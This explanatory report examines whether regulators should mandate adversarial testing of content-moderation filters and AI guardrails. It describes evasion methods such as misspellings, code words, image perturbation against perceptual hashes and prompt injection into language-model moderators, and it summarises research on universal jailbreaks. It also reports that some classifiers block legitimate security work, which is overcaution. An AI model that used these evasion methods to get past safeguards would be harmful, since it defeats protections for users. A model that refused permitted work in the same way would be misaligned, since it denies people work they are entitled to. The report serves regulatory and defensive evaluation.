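# Should regulators require adversarial testing of automated moderation and safety filters?

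## Filters, tests and the forms a legal duty could take

Content moderation means finding material that breaks the law or a service's own rules, and then removing it, limiting its reach or labelling it. Large online platforms do much of this with filters, which are automated systems that detect such material and block, remove, limit or flag it, often before any user has seen it. Companies that run chatbots and image generators put similar filters around their AI models. People who want to post or obtain forbidden material try to get past these filters by misspelling slurs, cropping known images, or wrapping a forbidden request in a harmless-looking story. A filter can therefore do well on everyday posts and badly against someone who is trying to beat it, and lawmakers have to decide whether to make companies test how well their filters withstand such attempts.

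Three laws recur in this debate. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law of 2022, requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions. Its strictest duties, including a yearly outside audit, apply to "very large services", meaning platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly EU users and that the European Commission has designated. They already include ChatGPT, which now counts as a very large search engine according to the Commission's *Gesetz über digitale Dienste* (2026), a German-language notice from 31 August. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires social media and search services to assess and reduce the risk that users meet illegal content or content harmful to children, and the communications regulator Ofcom enforces it. The EU AI Act of 2024 sets rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models beneath many of them, with stricter rules where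 the risk is higher.

### How filters reach a decision

The simplest filters recognise only files that someone has already judged illegal. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with a list of hashes of known illegal material. A cryptographic hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays similar as long as the image stays similar. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) gives a simplified example in which software turns a photograph grey, shrinks it, lays a five-by-five grid over it and writes 1 or 0 for each square, depending on whether the square is brighter or darker than the average. The resulting 25 digits are the hash. To compare two images, the software computes the distance between their hashes and declares a match if it is no greater than a threshold the platform chooses.

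Suppose that *d* is the share of digits that differ, and that *ε* is 0.10. A re-saved copy that differs in two of the 25 digits has a distance of 0.08 and matches. If someone edits the picture so that four digits flip, the distance is 0.16 and the copy gets through, although a person would recognise it at once. Raising *ε* to 0.20 would catch it, but would also catch more of the innocent pictures that have a similar pattern of light and dark. Real hash functions are more elaborate, but the trade-off is the same. Hash matching also compares whole images without identifying what they depict. In Ofcom's example, two near-identical photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not. New abuse material is not on the list, so it passes.

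Platforms use trained classifiers for material that nobody has seen before. People label a large set of posts as violating or permitted, and a training procedure adjusts a statistical model until its output fits those labels. The model then gives each new post a score, say 0.83 for hate speech. The company picks a threshold, and the filter acts on whatever scores above it. The company may well pick two, so that the filter removes a post above 0.95 and sends anything between 0.70 and 0.95 to a human moderator. Someone trying to evade the filter doesn't need to know these numbers, because they can keep changing the spelling until the post stays up.

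A language model used as a moderator works from written rules. The platform puts its hate-speech policy and the post into a single prompt and asks for a verdict, sometimes with a reason. When the policy changes, staff can edit the text without retraining anything. Such a model can also take account of context, for instance when a user quotes a slur in order to complain about it. The new weakness is that the post is itself text that goes into the prompt, so an evader can write into it an instruction to approve the post. Injection attacks appear in the glossary of Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) as one form of adversarial attack, next to small disturbances of the input. (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.)

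Guardrails are the filters around an AI model. One may check the user's request before it reaches the model, and another may check the answer or finished image before the user sees it. Each check can be a word list, a classifier or a language model such as Meta's Llama Guard. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) describes a hypothetical social media platform that attacks its own new chatbot, finds that deliberately misspelled prompts get past the content filters, and extends its list of prohibited prompts. The model may also have learned to refuse some requests during training, so a tester who gets a refusal does not automatically know whether it came from a guardrail or the model itself. This matters if the law sets a standard for the filter alone.

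### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 posts, and 50 of them are hate speech under its rules. The filter removes 60 posts, of which 40 are hate speech and 20 are permitted.

- Recall is the share of violating posts that the filter catches: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of what it catches that really breaks the rule: 40 of 60, or 67%.
- The false positive rate is the share of permitted posts that it wrongly catches: 20 of 950, or about 2%.

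The last two figures describe the same 20 mistakes, but they differ so much because permitted posts vastly outnumber hateful ones. Overall accuracy, the share of all 1,000 posts that the filter sorts correctly, is 97%. This measure is close to worthless, since a filter that removed nothing would score 95%.

Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually adds false positives. In draft guidance on hash matching for intimate images, Ofcom says companies that tune the technology for recall should expect to need people to review a greater share of the matches. Platforms make many mistaken decisions, and they reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

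### How much platforms leave to filters

Under the DSA, platforms send the Commission a "statement of reasons" for each moderation decision that restricts a user's content. At the start of September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.80 billion statements from 367 platforms over six months, with 43% of decisions fully automated. Deloitte's *Responding to external scrutiny from civil society in the age of AI*, with references correct as of April 2026, gives an earlier figure of 49% as the share of removal decisions that were fully automated. The difference is weak evidence of any retreat from automation, because the database figures cover a rolling six months and the two percentages may not measure quite the same thing.

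Neither number is very informative about hate speech or abuse imagery. The most common ground in the database is a catch-all for other breaches of a platform's terms, followed by unsafe or prohibited products and then consumer information infringements, so a good part of the 3.80 billion concerns things for sale.

Individual platforms' entries are harder still to interpret. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared 630 million statements that eight large platforms filed for the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own summary reports. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although their summary reports described extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly everything as non-automated even though it dated the decisions to the day the content appeared,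 which the researchers call implausible. The true share of automated decisions on social media is therefore unknown. The European Commission discussed such inconsistencies with the very large services and national regulators on 2 December 2026, at its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

The summary reports must also state how well the filters work. These are the overall figures that Trujillo and colleagues extracted, in per cent:

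| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100.0 | 96.0 | 52.0 |
| Instagram | 100.0 | 97.0 | 73.0 |
| LinkedIn | 99.0 | 98.0 | 87.0 |
| Pinterest | 92.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 |
| Snapchat | 84.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| TikTok | 91.8 | 97.6 | 93.8 |
| X | 98.8 | 99.8 | 98.7 |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9 | 86.4 | 0.15 |

By Facebook's own count, its filters miss almost half of the violating material. YouTube's recall probably reflects an odd way of counting rather than a filter that catches nothing, but a reader of the report can't tell. The companies produced all these numbers themselves, and Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, point out that self-reporting leaves room for selective disclosure. They propose that regulators check the companies' statements against internal data. Even that check would leave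 a gap, because a company learns little about posts altered to fool the filter by measuring recall on everyday posts.

### A performance test, an adversarial test and an audit of one filter

The hate-speech filter's 80% recall figure comes from a performance test. Testers draw a sample of ordinary posts, trained people label them, and the testers compare the labels with the filter's decisions.

For an adversarial test they take the 50 hateful posts and rewrite them. They swap letters for digits, put spaces inside slurs, use code words that insiders understand, or move the text into a picture. Someone checks that each post is still hateful. Then the testers run the posts through the filter and count again. If it now catches 20 of the 50, recall under attack is 40%, and the drop from 80% is a measure of the filter's robustness. (The numbers are invented; real drops vary a great deal with the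 filter and the attack.)

Testers can work from a fixed list of altered posts, or they can improvise and follow up whatever seems to work, which people usually call red teaming. Ofcom finds red teaming appealing for AI models because testers can update their attacks as offenders change their language. But the results are hard to compare because every exercise uses different attacks. A company could score better because its testers were less inventive, which makes it difficult for a regulator to hold several companies to one standard.

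An auditor checks whether the company meets its legal duty. For the same filter, she might read the hate-speech policy, check that staff measured the filter's errors every quarter and acted on them, interview engineers and review a sample of decisions. She may also run her own tests, but an audit does not have to include any. If the duty only requires a sensible process, the company can pass without anyone having done anything wrong, even though its filter misses 60% of the rewritten posts. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) similarly warn that the DSA's risk assessments and audits do not address whether companies keep users safe.

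To prepare its advice to the UK government on tools that detect terrorism and child abuse content, Ofcom sought comment on two methods of assessing them in *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2024). One was an audit of evidence submitted by the tool's developer. The other was independent performance testing, in which, as Ofcom later explained, the regulator or an outside assessor would have run all tools of one category on the same dataset. In May 2026, Ofcom backed the audit and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

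### From no duty to a pass mark

Supporters of a testing duty argue that companies have little reason to look hard for failures they would then have to admit, and that ordinary performance figures do not show the failures that determined offenders exploit. They add that offenders probe the filters anyway, so without a duty the regulator and the public may be the last to learn what gets through.

Opponents reply that a test becomes outdated once evaders change their methods, that detailed results would show evaders how to get past the filters, and that companies would do more good by spending the money on improving the filters. They also fear that a company under pressure to show high recall would tighten its filters and remove more lawful speech.

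Much depends on which duty one has in mind. From weakest to strongest, the main options are:

1. No duty. The company decides whether to test, how, and whether to tell anyone. Ofcom left red teaming of AI models there in 2024, when it published ten good practices and required none of them. Every major model developer already claimed to do some red teaming by then.
2. Testing by the company itself. The law says that the company must test, and perhaps that it must keep records. Its own staff know the system best and have full access to it, but they also choose the attacks and mark the results.
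3. Testing by an independent party that the company pays. The DSA's audits work on this footing. Payment gives the examiner a reason to be lenient, though not always a decisive one: Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.
4. Testing by an accredited party or by the regulator. A public body approves the testers or does the work itself, so the company has less say over who examines it. The UK's accreditation scheme is something else, since there Ofcom, or someone it appoints, accredits the detection tool and not the tester. Ofcom can then order a service to use an accredited tool if it considers this necessary and proportionate.
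5. A pass mark with penalties. The filter must reach a set result, and a company whose filter falls short has to repair it or pay a fine.

The order is rough, because a law could set a pass mark for tests that the company runs itself, and a regulator could test filters without any power to punish a bad result. A standard also doesn't have to contain a number. On 4 September 2026 the UK government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), which a tool must meet before Ofcom can accredit it. Ofcom had advised the government to base those standards on principles, with no requirement to test tools on any particular dataset.

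## How filters perform when people try to evade them

The hypothetical filter in the last section lost half its recall when testers rewrote the posts, and real filters often lose as much. The evidence is most extensive for English text and AI models, and less so for images. Little of it comes from inside a social media platform.

### Hate speech that avoids the usual words

People can evade a hate-speech filter by leaving out the words it was trained to detect. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) measured how well five commercial services handle such posts: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service, and Perspective API from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Websites send these services a text and get back a score. The researchers sent more than five million queries in 2024, with only black-box access,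 so they could see the scores but not how they were calculated.

The test posts came from four existing English datasets, each half hateful and half permitted. Two of them make the most telling comparison. Civil Comments supplied 50,000 fairly long comments by real people, in which the hate is mostly explicit. ToxiGen supplied 7,800 shorter statements, many of them machine-written, in which it is mostly implied. One ToxiGen statement ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, without a slur or the name of any group. These are the results in per cent, with the paper's miss rates turned into recall:

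| Service | Recall, Civil Comments | Recall, ToxiGen | False positive rate, Civil Comments | False positive rate, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 91.9 | 48.1 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Google | 98.2 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 39.1 |
| Microsoft | 71.9 | 36.1 | 20.4 | 16.4 |
| OpenAI | 74.4 | 66.8 | 17.1 | 5.6 |
| Perspective | 79.1 | 24.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

(OpenAI's ToxiGen figures don't add up. On a half-and-half dataset they imply an accuracy of about 81%, while the paper gives 70%. If the accuracy is right, recall was nearer 46%.)

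Perspective is the clearest case. It catches four in five hateful comments on Civil Comments and wrongly flags about one permitted comment in thirty, but on ToxiGen it misses three quarters of the hateful text. A buyer who saw only the Civil Comments results would think it a good filter. Jigsaw's documentation reports scores of 0.97 to 0.99 on a measure of how reliably the filter rates a hateful post above a permitted one, where 0.5 is chance. Hartmann and colleagues also got 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, but they got 0.83, 0.74 and 0.70 on the other three datasets.

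Some of the recall is lost because of where the cut-off for flagging is set. Perspective's ranking score of 0.83 means that it usually scores ToxiGen's hateful statements higher than the harmless ones, but most of the hateful statements still score below the cut-off. A website could catch more of them by lowering the cut-off, and Google's row in the table suggests how much this could increase false positives. Google has the best recall on Civil Comments, but it also flags more than half of the permitted comments.

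The comparison isn't a clean adversarial test because the two datasets don't contain original and rewritten versions of the same comments. They differ in length, authorship and subject as well as in how openly the hate appears. A third dataset, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, is a useful check because people wrote its 33,000 posts and much of its hate is also implied. On this dataset, recall was 75% for Amazon, 78% for Google, 58% for Microsoft, 47% for OpenAI and 45% for Perspective. The losses are smaller than on ToxiGen for most services, but still large for Perspective and OpenAI.

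### Which groups bear the errors

Averages hide extreme results for some groups. Google's service flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 statements about Jewish people, half of which were harmless. Its false positive rate reached 99% for some groups. Microsoft's service missed much of the hate aimed at Asian and Latin American people. On a set of ToxiGen posts weighted towards LGBTQIA+ people, it was no better than chance at ranking hateful posts above harmless ones. Most services also missed much of the hate against disabled people.

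To find out why, Hartmann and colleagues changed only the name of the group in a sentence, using about 35,000 sentence pairs. If a filter judged what was said about people, the swap should make little difference. Most names for minority groups raised the hate score. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised it in every service and every sample, "gay" especially strongly. Names for Latin American people mostly lowered it. This is the most convincing part of the study, because here the researchers did control what changed.

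It also explains how one filter can block too much and too little at once. A filter that relies on group names will flag a gay man's post about his own life and pass a hateful post that refers to gay men by a new code word.

The researchers read about 2,000 of the errors. Depending on the service, implied hate accounted for 19 to 28% of the misses and paraphrased names for the target group for another 8 to 15%. Unusual spellings accounted for 3% at most, but the datasets were not designed to test deliberately misspelled slurs and contained few of them, so this figure doesn't show how well the services catch them. The false positives included neutral mentions of a group (6 to 27%) and posts arguing against hate (6 to 9%). The researchers also disagreed with some of the labels and judged roughly one in ten of the supposed misses not to be hateful, so the services' true recall is probably a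 little higher than the table shows.

Some of these faults were already known. HateCheck, an earlier suite of short test posts, has separate tests for features such as negation, reclaimed slurs and posts that quote hate to oppose it. In the original tests, Perspective did better than the academic models of the time but had trouble with all three. Only one of HateCheck's 29 tests covers implied hate, so a good overall score could have hidden the largest weakness that Hartmann and colleagues found. Their own study covers only English text, and the companies may have changed all five services since 2024.

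### Known images, slightly changed

People evade hash matching by altering a known image just enough that it no longer matches its entry on the list but is still recognisable.

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested perceptual hashing as proposed for encrypted messaging, where software on the user's phone would check each image before sending it. They altered images while preserving their content, and more than 99.9% escaped detection. This setting favours evaders because they can study the software on their own phones. A platform that matches images on its own servers reveals less about its filter, so the figure is better read as a worst case than as the share of altered images such a platform should expect to miss.

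Loosening the threshold would make evasion harder, but it would also produce more false matches, especially with a long list, because every entry is another chance of an accidental match. Suppose the chance of an innocent image matching a given entry is one in a billion. With a million entries, about one innocent image in a thousand will match something, so a service that carries 100 million images a day will get about 100,000 false matches daily. If a looser threshold makes each accidental match ten times as likely, that rises to about a million a day. These figures are hypothetical, but Jain and colleagues estimated that thresholds loose enough to make their attack harder would probably flag more than a billion images a day.

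Either a person has to review those matches or the service has to act on them without review, and with abuse imagery a false match can put an innocent person under suspicion. So a platform can't make its filter more robust by loosening the threshold without accepting these drawbacks. It can add a classifier that judges what an image shows, but the classifier will also make errors, and the text results above don't show how often it would do so with images.

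### Getting past the safeguards of AI models

Testers usually attack all of an AI model's safeguards at once, both the guardrails around the model and the refusals it learned in training. A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets a forbidden answer despite these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by late 2025. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the answers obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Recall under attack is therefore a poor way to tell good safeguards from bad, because it collapsed for every system given enough work. The amount of work varied widely, however. When the institute's experts tried to obtain help with biological misuse from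 two leading systems released six months apart, the first took 10 minutes and a publicly known attack, while the second took more than seven hours and required them to develop a new attack.

That fortyfold increase comes from one of the most heavily defended subjects, and it doesn't carry over to others. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Hate speech and harassment are closer to those other categories, so the ten-minute figure is more relevant to content moderation. More capable models don't necessarily have better safeguards either. In data from a public attack competition, the AI Security Institute found that a model's general ability explained less than a tenth of the differences in robustness, which it attributes mostly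 to how much effort companies put into defence.

Developers' own reports contain some of the same evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that, in ordinary use and before any outside filter acts, about 0.056% of the model's conversation turns might break the company's harassment policy. It also reports that the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards after six hours of expert work, and that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. The two results concern different harms, but they show that a low failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to how a system will perform against a determined attacker. OpenAI later changed the safeguards, but the institute could not check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

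### One set of attacks on four models

Hours of expert work are hard to compare between teams. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues instead ran the same attacks on four models for FAR.AI (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They combined known techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500. The team tested the attacks on forbidden requests about chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of these fields.

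| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last two costs, from FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), are lower bounds. Even if 1,000 attempts find nothing, the true success rate could still be three or four in a thousand. All the costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

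Expertise made a big difference where the safeguards were weak. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. Testers who pick attacks at random can therefore make a filter look much stronger than it is.

A test that finds no universal jailbreak can still have missed one. The automated grader missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-checked sample. If it missed that share of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on 90% of the requests would register as 69% and would not count as universal. Timm and colleagues argue, reasonably, that this doesn't change the ranking, but it does make their findings of zero universal jailbreaks less certain. So does their decision to leave out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. They also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although experts at the UK's AI Security Institute had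 found one in six hours. OpenAI's updates between the two tests may explain part of the difference, and the choice of attacks may explain the rest. In February 2026 the institute had also announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### From one model generation to the next

Newer models are often harder to jailbreak, but not always. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with its predecessor, Grok 4.3. An expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the old model and none on the new one. In the other four fields, the new model was as weak as the old one or weaker.

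OpenAI reports a clearer improvement. On its own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Sol is one of the two models that FAR.AI failed to break, probably because the filters around Sol stopped much of what the model itself would have answered. The two sets of attacks also differ. To strengthen those defences, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before releasing the GPT-5.6 models.

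Claude Fable 5 did well in FAR.AI's test after Anthropic had dealt with a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and within days the US government restricted it because of the jailbreak. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, once Anthropic had dealt with the problem, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. FAR.AI ran its test two weeks later, and a test in the second week of June might have gone differently. People also disagree about what counts as a failure. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a bypass that a hacker announced soon after the launch and that Anthropic said was not a real jailbreak.

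Strong safeguards can hinder legitimate users, and FAR.AI's ranking doesn't measure this. All its test requests were harmful, so a model that refused everything would have come first. Fable 5 blocks some legitimate work on purpose. Anthropic expected it to refuse penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with the owner's permission, until the company had better ways of telling who was asking. Anthropic reports that the later Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but that its classifiers still block some harmless requests and trigger more often than those of Opus 5, another Anthropic model. In some cases users are hindered less than they would be by a refusal, because Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers pass the request to a weaker model, Anthropic explains.

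### From a failed test to harm on a live service

A filter is rarely the only safeguard against harmful posts. The services that Hartmann and colleagues tested return scores, and each website decides how to use them, for instance to send doubtful posts to a human moderator. Jigsaw advises customers against leaving the decision to Perspective alone. Users can also report posts that get through. A recall of 25% in the laboratory therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of implied hate stays online. Tests that campaigners and regulators run on live platforms come closer to measuring how much does.

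These other defences also have gaps. Moderators tend to trust the filter's score, and they never see a post that scored too low for review unless someone reports it. Reports depend on a reader who objects, and there may be none in a closed group that exists to share abuse images. In a private conversation with a chatbot, the only reader is the person who wanted the forbidden answer.

Chatbot companies have other ways to intervene. OpenAI can review and suspend accounts that repeatedly trigger its cybersecurity monitors, so an attacker who needs thousands of attempts may lose access before one succeeds. A forbidden answer may also be wrong, or useless to someone without training. The AI Security Institute gives this as a reason not to measure risk by whether a model complies. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers they obtained were accurate.

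The harm from a filter's loss of robustness also depends on how many people try to exploit it. The invented filter from earlier misses 20% of ordinary hateful posts and 60% of those rewritten to fool it. If one hateful post in a hundred is rewritten, the filter misses 20.4% overall, and hardly anyone would notice the weakness. If half are rewritten, it misses 40%. The studies here measure how often filters fail on altered material, but not how much of the material on a live service has been altered.

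## How an adversarial test is designed and scored

A filter's recall under attack depends on who attacks it, how long they keep trying and what the testers count as getting through. So two teams can test the same filter correctly and report very different figures. Someone has to settle these points and write them down before a regulator can use either figure.

### Choosing the rule and the evader

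Testers begin with a single rule, such as a ban on hate speech, from either the company's terms or the law. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, note that platforms have already turned their own rules into instructions for moderators, while a legal definition would first have to be turned into a guide that people without legal training can apply. Testing against the company's rule is therefore easier, but a company with a narrow rule then has less content to catch.

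Next, the testers describe the evader they want to imitate, including the person's skill, time, number of attempts and knowledge of the filter. A teenager insulting a classmate may try three spellings and give up. A group that sells drugs through a platform can spend weeks looking for ways past the filter, share whatever works and accept losing a few accounts. Someone with a copy of the filter can run a program to search for its weaknesses.

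Security engineers call a description of the assumed attacker a threat model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare attack success rates (the share of attacks that get through) without checking that the threat models match. They want each test to specify the attacker's goal, the conditions the attacker works under and what counts as success. Without that, the comparison may be like a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. A regulator would make the same mistake by ranking two platforms if the testers had ten attempts per post on one and a thousand on the other.

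### Building the test set

To measure a filter's recall, testers need a sample of violating posts. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, distinguish samples of what people upload from samples of what remains after moderation. Of the two, only uploads are suitable for measuring recall, because violating posts that are still visible are mostly ones the filter missed, and even a good filter would score close to zero on them. Outsiders can usually collect only visible posts, so they have to write violating posts themselves or take them from research datasets.

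Sekwenz and colleagues propose a way of labelling posts for DSA audits that would also suit an adversarial test. Experts write a codebook listing the relevant legal provisions or rules. At least two people label each post, and a panel of specialists settles their disagreements. The labellers need to see the surrounding conversation, because a reply that only agrees with the previous post may be harmless or may endorse an antisemitic statement.

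A common measure of how well two labellers agree is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two labellers each call half the posts violating, they would agree on 50% of posts by chance. If they agree on 90%, Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.8. A low κ means that people can't apply the rule consistently, so it makes little sense to fail a filter because its recall is a few points too low.

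The test set also needs permitted posts, including some that look like evasion: posts with typing errors, dialect spellings or reclaimed slurs, and posts that quote hate to oppose it. Otherwise a company could pass by blocking everything with odd spelling.

Then the testers alter the violating posts. They keep each original and compare the filter's decisions on both versions, so they can be fairly sure that any difference comes from the alteration. It is worth using several techniques and recording which one produced each post, since a filter may catch most posts with swapped letters but none with text inside a picture.

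An alteration can also make a post harmless. If so many letters change that no reader recognises the slur, the filter is right to let the post through. Human reviewers therefore have to check the altered posts again, ideally without knowing what the filter did with them. Suppose the filter catches 300 of 500 altered posts, an apparent recall of 60%. The reviewers find that 60 of the 500 no longer break the rule, and that the filter had let 50 of those through. It caught 290 of the remaining 440, so its actual recall is 66%.

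### Scoring the result

The testers report recall separately for the original and altered posts, along with the false positive rate on the permitted ones. They should also give a margin of error, which is about 4 percentage points either way for a recall of 66% on 440 posts and would be about 13 on 50 posts. Separate results for each language and technique are more useful to the people repairing the filter, but require a much larger test set.

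It is usually clear whether a platform's filter acted on a post, but a chatbot's answer has to be judged, and testers often leave this to software. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tried eight automated graders on the same answers from two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. For 520 answers from Llama 3, one grader counted 1.9% of the attacks as successful and another counted 7.7%. The researchers' own labels gave 5.0%.

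The choice of grader changed which model looked safer. The grader with the low figure rated Llama 3 more robust, mainly because it did not count many of the fake news stories and reviews that Llama 3 had written. OpenAI's moderation service, which gave the high figure, rated Llama 3 less robust, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The human labels showed hardly any difference between the models.

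The success rate also depends on the cut-off. When a grader scored the answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. A company allowed to choose the grader and the cut-off after seeing the answers can therefore improve its result without changing its safeguards.

These differences matter less when the effect being measured is large. All eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers to this attack, and all ranked a second, much stronger attack far above it. The human labels came from one person, so they are a reference point rather than ground truth. Wan and colleagues sensibly recommend that testers state what they count as harm, check the grader against a small human-labelled sample, and publish the cut-off.

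Once the company has the results, it repairs the filter, and the testers test the filter again on new items. If they reused the old items, the company could pass by adding the misspellings its filter had missed to a word list, and new misspellings would still get through.

### What a drop in recall means for ten million posts

Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day, and 0.1% of them, or 10,000, break the rule. If its filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 9,000 violating posts and misses 1,000. It also flags 1% of the 9,990,000 permitted posts, or 99,900, so only about 8% of the posts it flags break the rule.

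Now suppose half of the people who post violating material start altering it, and the filter catches 30% of the altered posts. Recall over all violating posts falls to 60%, and misses rise from 1,000 to 4,000. The company can lower the threshold until recall is back at 90%, but in this example that triples the false positive rate to 3%.

| | Violating posts caught | Violating posts missed | Permitted posts caught | Precision | Accuracy |
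|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before evasion | 9,000 | 1,000 | 99,900 | 8.3% | 98.99% |
| Under evasion | 6,000 | 4,000 | 99,900 | 5.7% | 98.96% |
| After lowering the threshold | 9,000 | 1,000 | 299,700 | 2.9% | 96.99% |

The lower threshold flags 3,000 more violating posts and 199,800 more permitted ones, or about 67 permitted posts for each additional violating one. No platform could sensibly delete posts at that ratio. If it sent every flagged post to moderators who needed 30 seconds for each, their daily work would grow from about 900 hours to about 2,600. If the test scored only recall under attack, the filter would appear fully repaired.

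Accuracy is again of little use, since it barely moves when the number of missed posts quadruples.

The example deliberately uses numbers that produce low precision. To reach the 96% precision that Facebook reports, this filter could catch no more than about 375 permitted posts a day, a false positive rate of roughly 0.004%. Platforms can get much closer to that rate by setting a high threshold, but doing so lowers recall.

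### Evaders who keep trying

So far we have assumed one attempt per violating post, but someone whose post is blocked can change it and try again. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Showing that a filter rarely fails takes many attempts. Suppose testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. A filter with a 1% failure rate would produce that result with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. If it is just below 1%, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 60% chance of getting through at least once. To show with the same confidence that this chance is at most 5%, the testers would need about 5,800 attempts without a success.

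Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can underestimate or overestimate an evader's chance of success. Evaders learn from their failures, so the fiftieth attempt is probably better than the first. But a 1% average may also mean that one post in a hundred always gets through and the other 99 never do, in which case someone who keeps resubmitting one of those 99 will fail every time.

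Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 malicious prompts to a model repeatedly. As they made its answers more random, the average success rate per attempt stayed mostly flat, but success rates varied much more from prompt to prompt. Testers should therefore report both the success rate per attempt and the share of items that got through at least once within the permitted number of attempts.

### What "accuracy" means in the Digital Services Act

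The DSA requires companies to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. It doesn't specify how to calculate accuracy, whose judgement of a post counts as correct, or which posts to include. Wei and colleagues pointed this out in 2023 and showed that a company taking the wording literally could report high accuracy for a poor filter. They built a crude filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, even though it found only a third of the toxic comments and more than 40% of what it removed was harmless.

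They propose that companies report precision and recall instead, basing this on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. They tie precision to freedom of expression, because removing a permitted post interferes with it, and recall to the right to non-discrimination, because leaving hate speech online bears on that right. They advise regulators to look at the two figures separately, because a combined score would not show whether a company removes too much or too little.

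The case for recall is strong. Precision is a less reliable guide to lost speech. In the table above, it falls from 8.3% to 5.7% under evasion, even though the filter catches the same number of permitted posts. A regulator who cares about lawful speech should also ask for the false positive rate or the number of permitted posts caught.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has since filled part of the gap by requiring companies to report accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system and to describe how they calculated them. But the instructions prescribe no formula, labelling standard or common set of posts. They specify recall "for automatically removed content", which is odd because recall depends on the violating posts that the filter did not remove. None of the listed indicators separates posts altered to evade the filter from ordinary ones. The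 very large services must also break the indicators down by language, but of the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues examined, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages.

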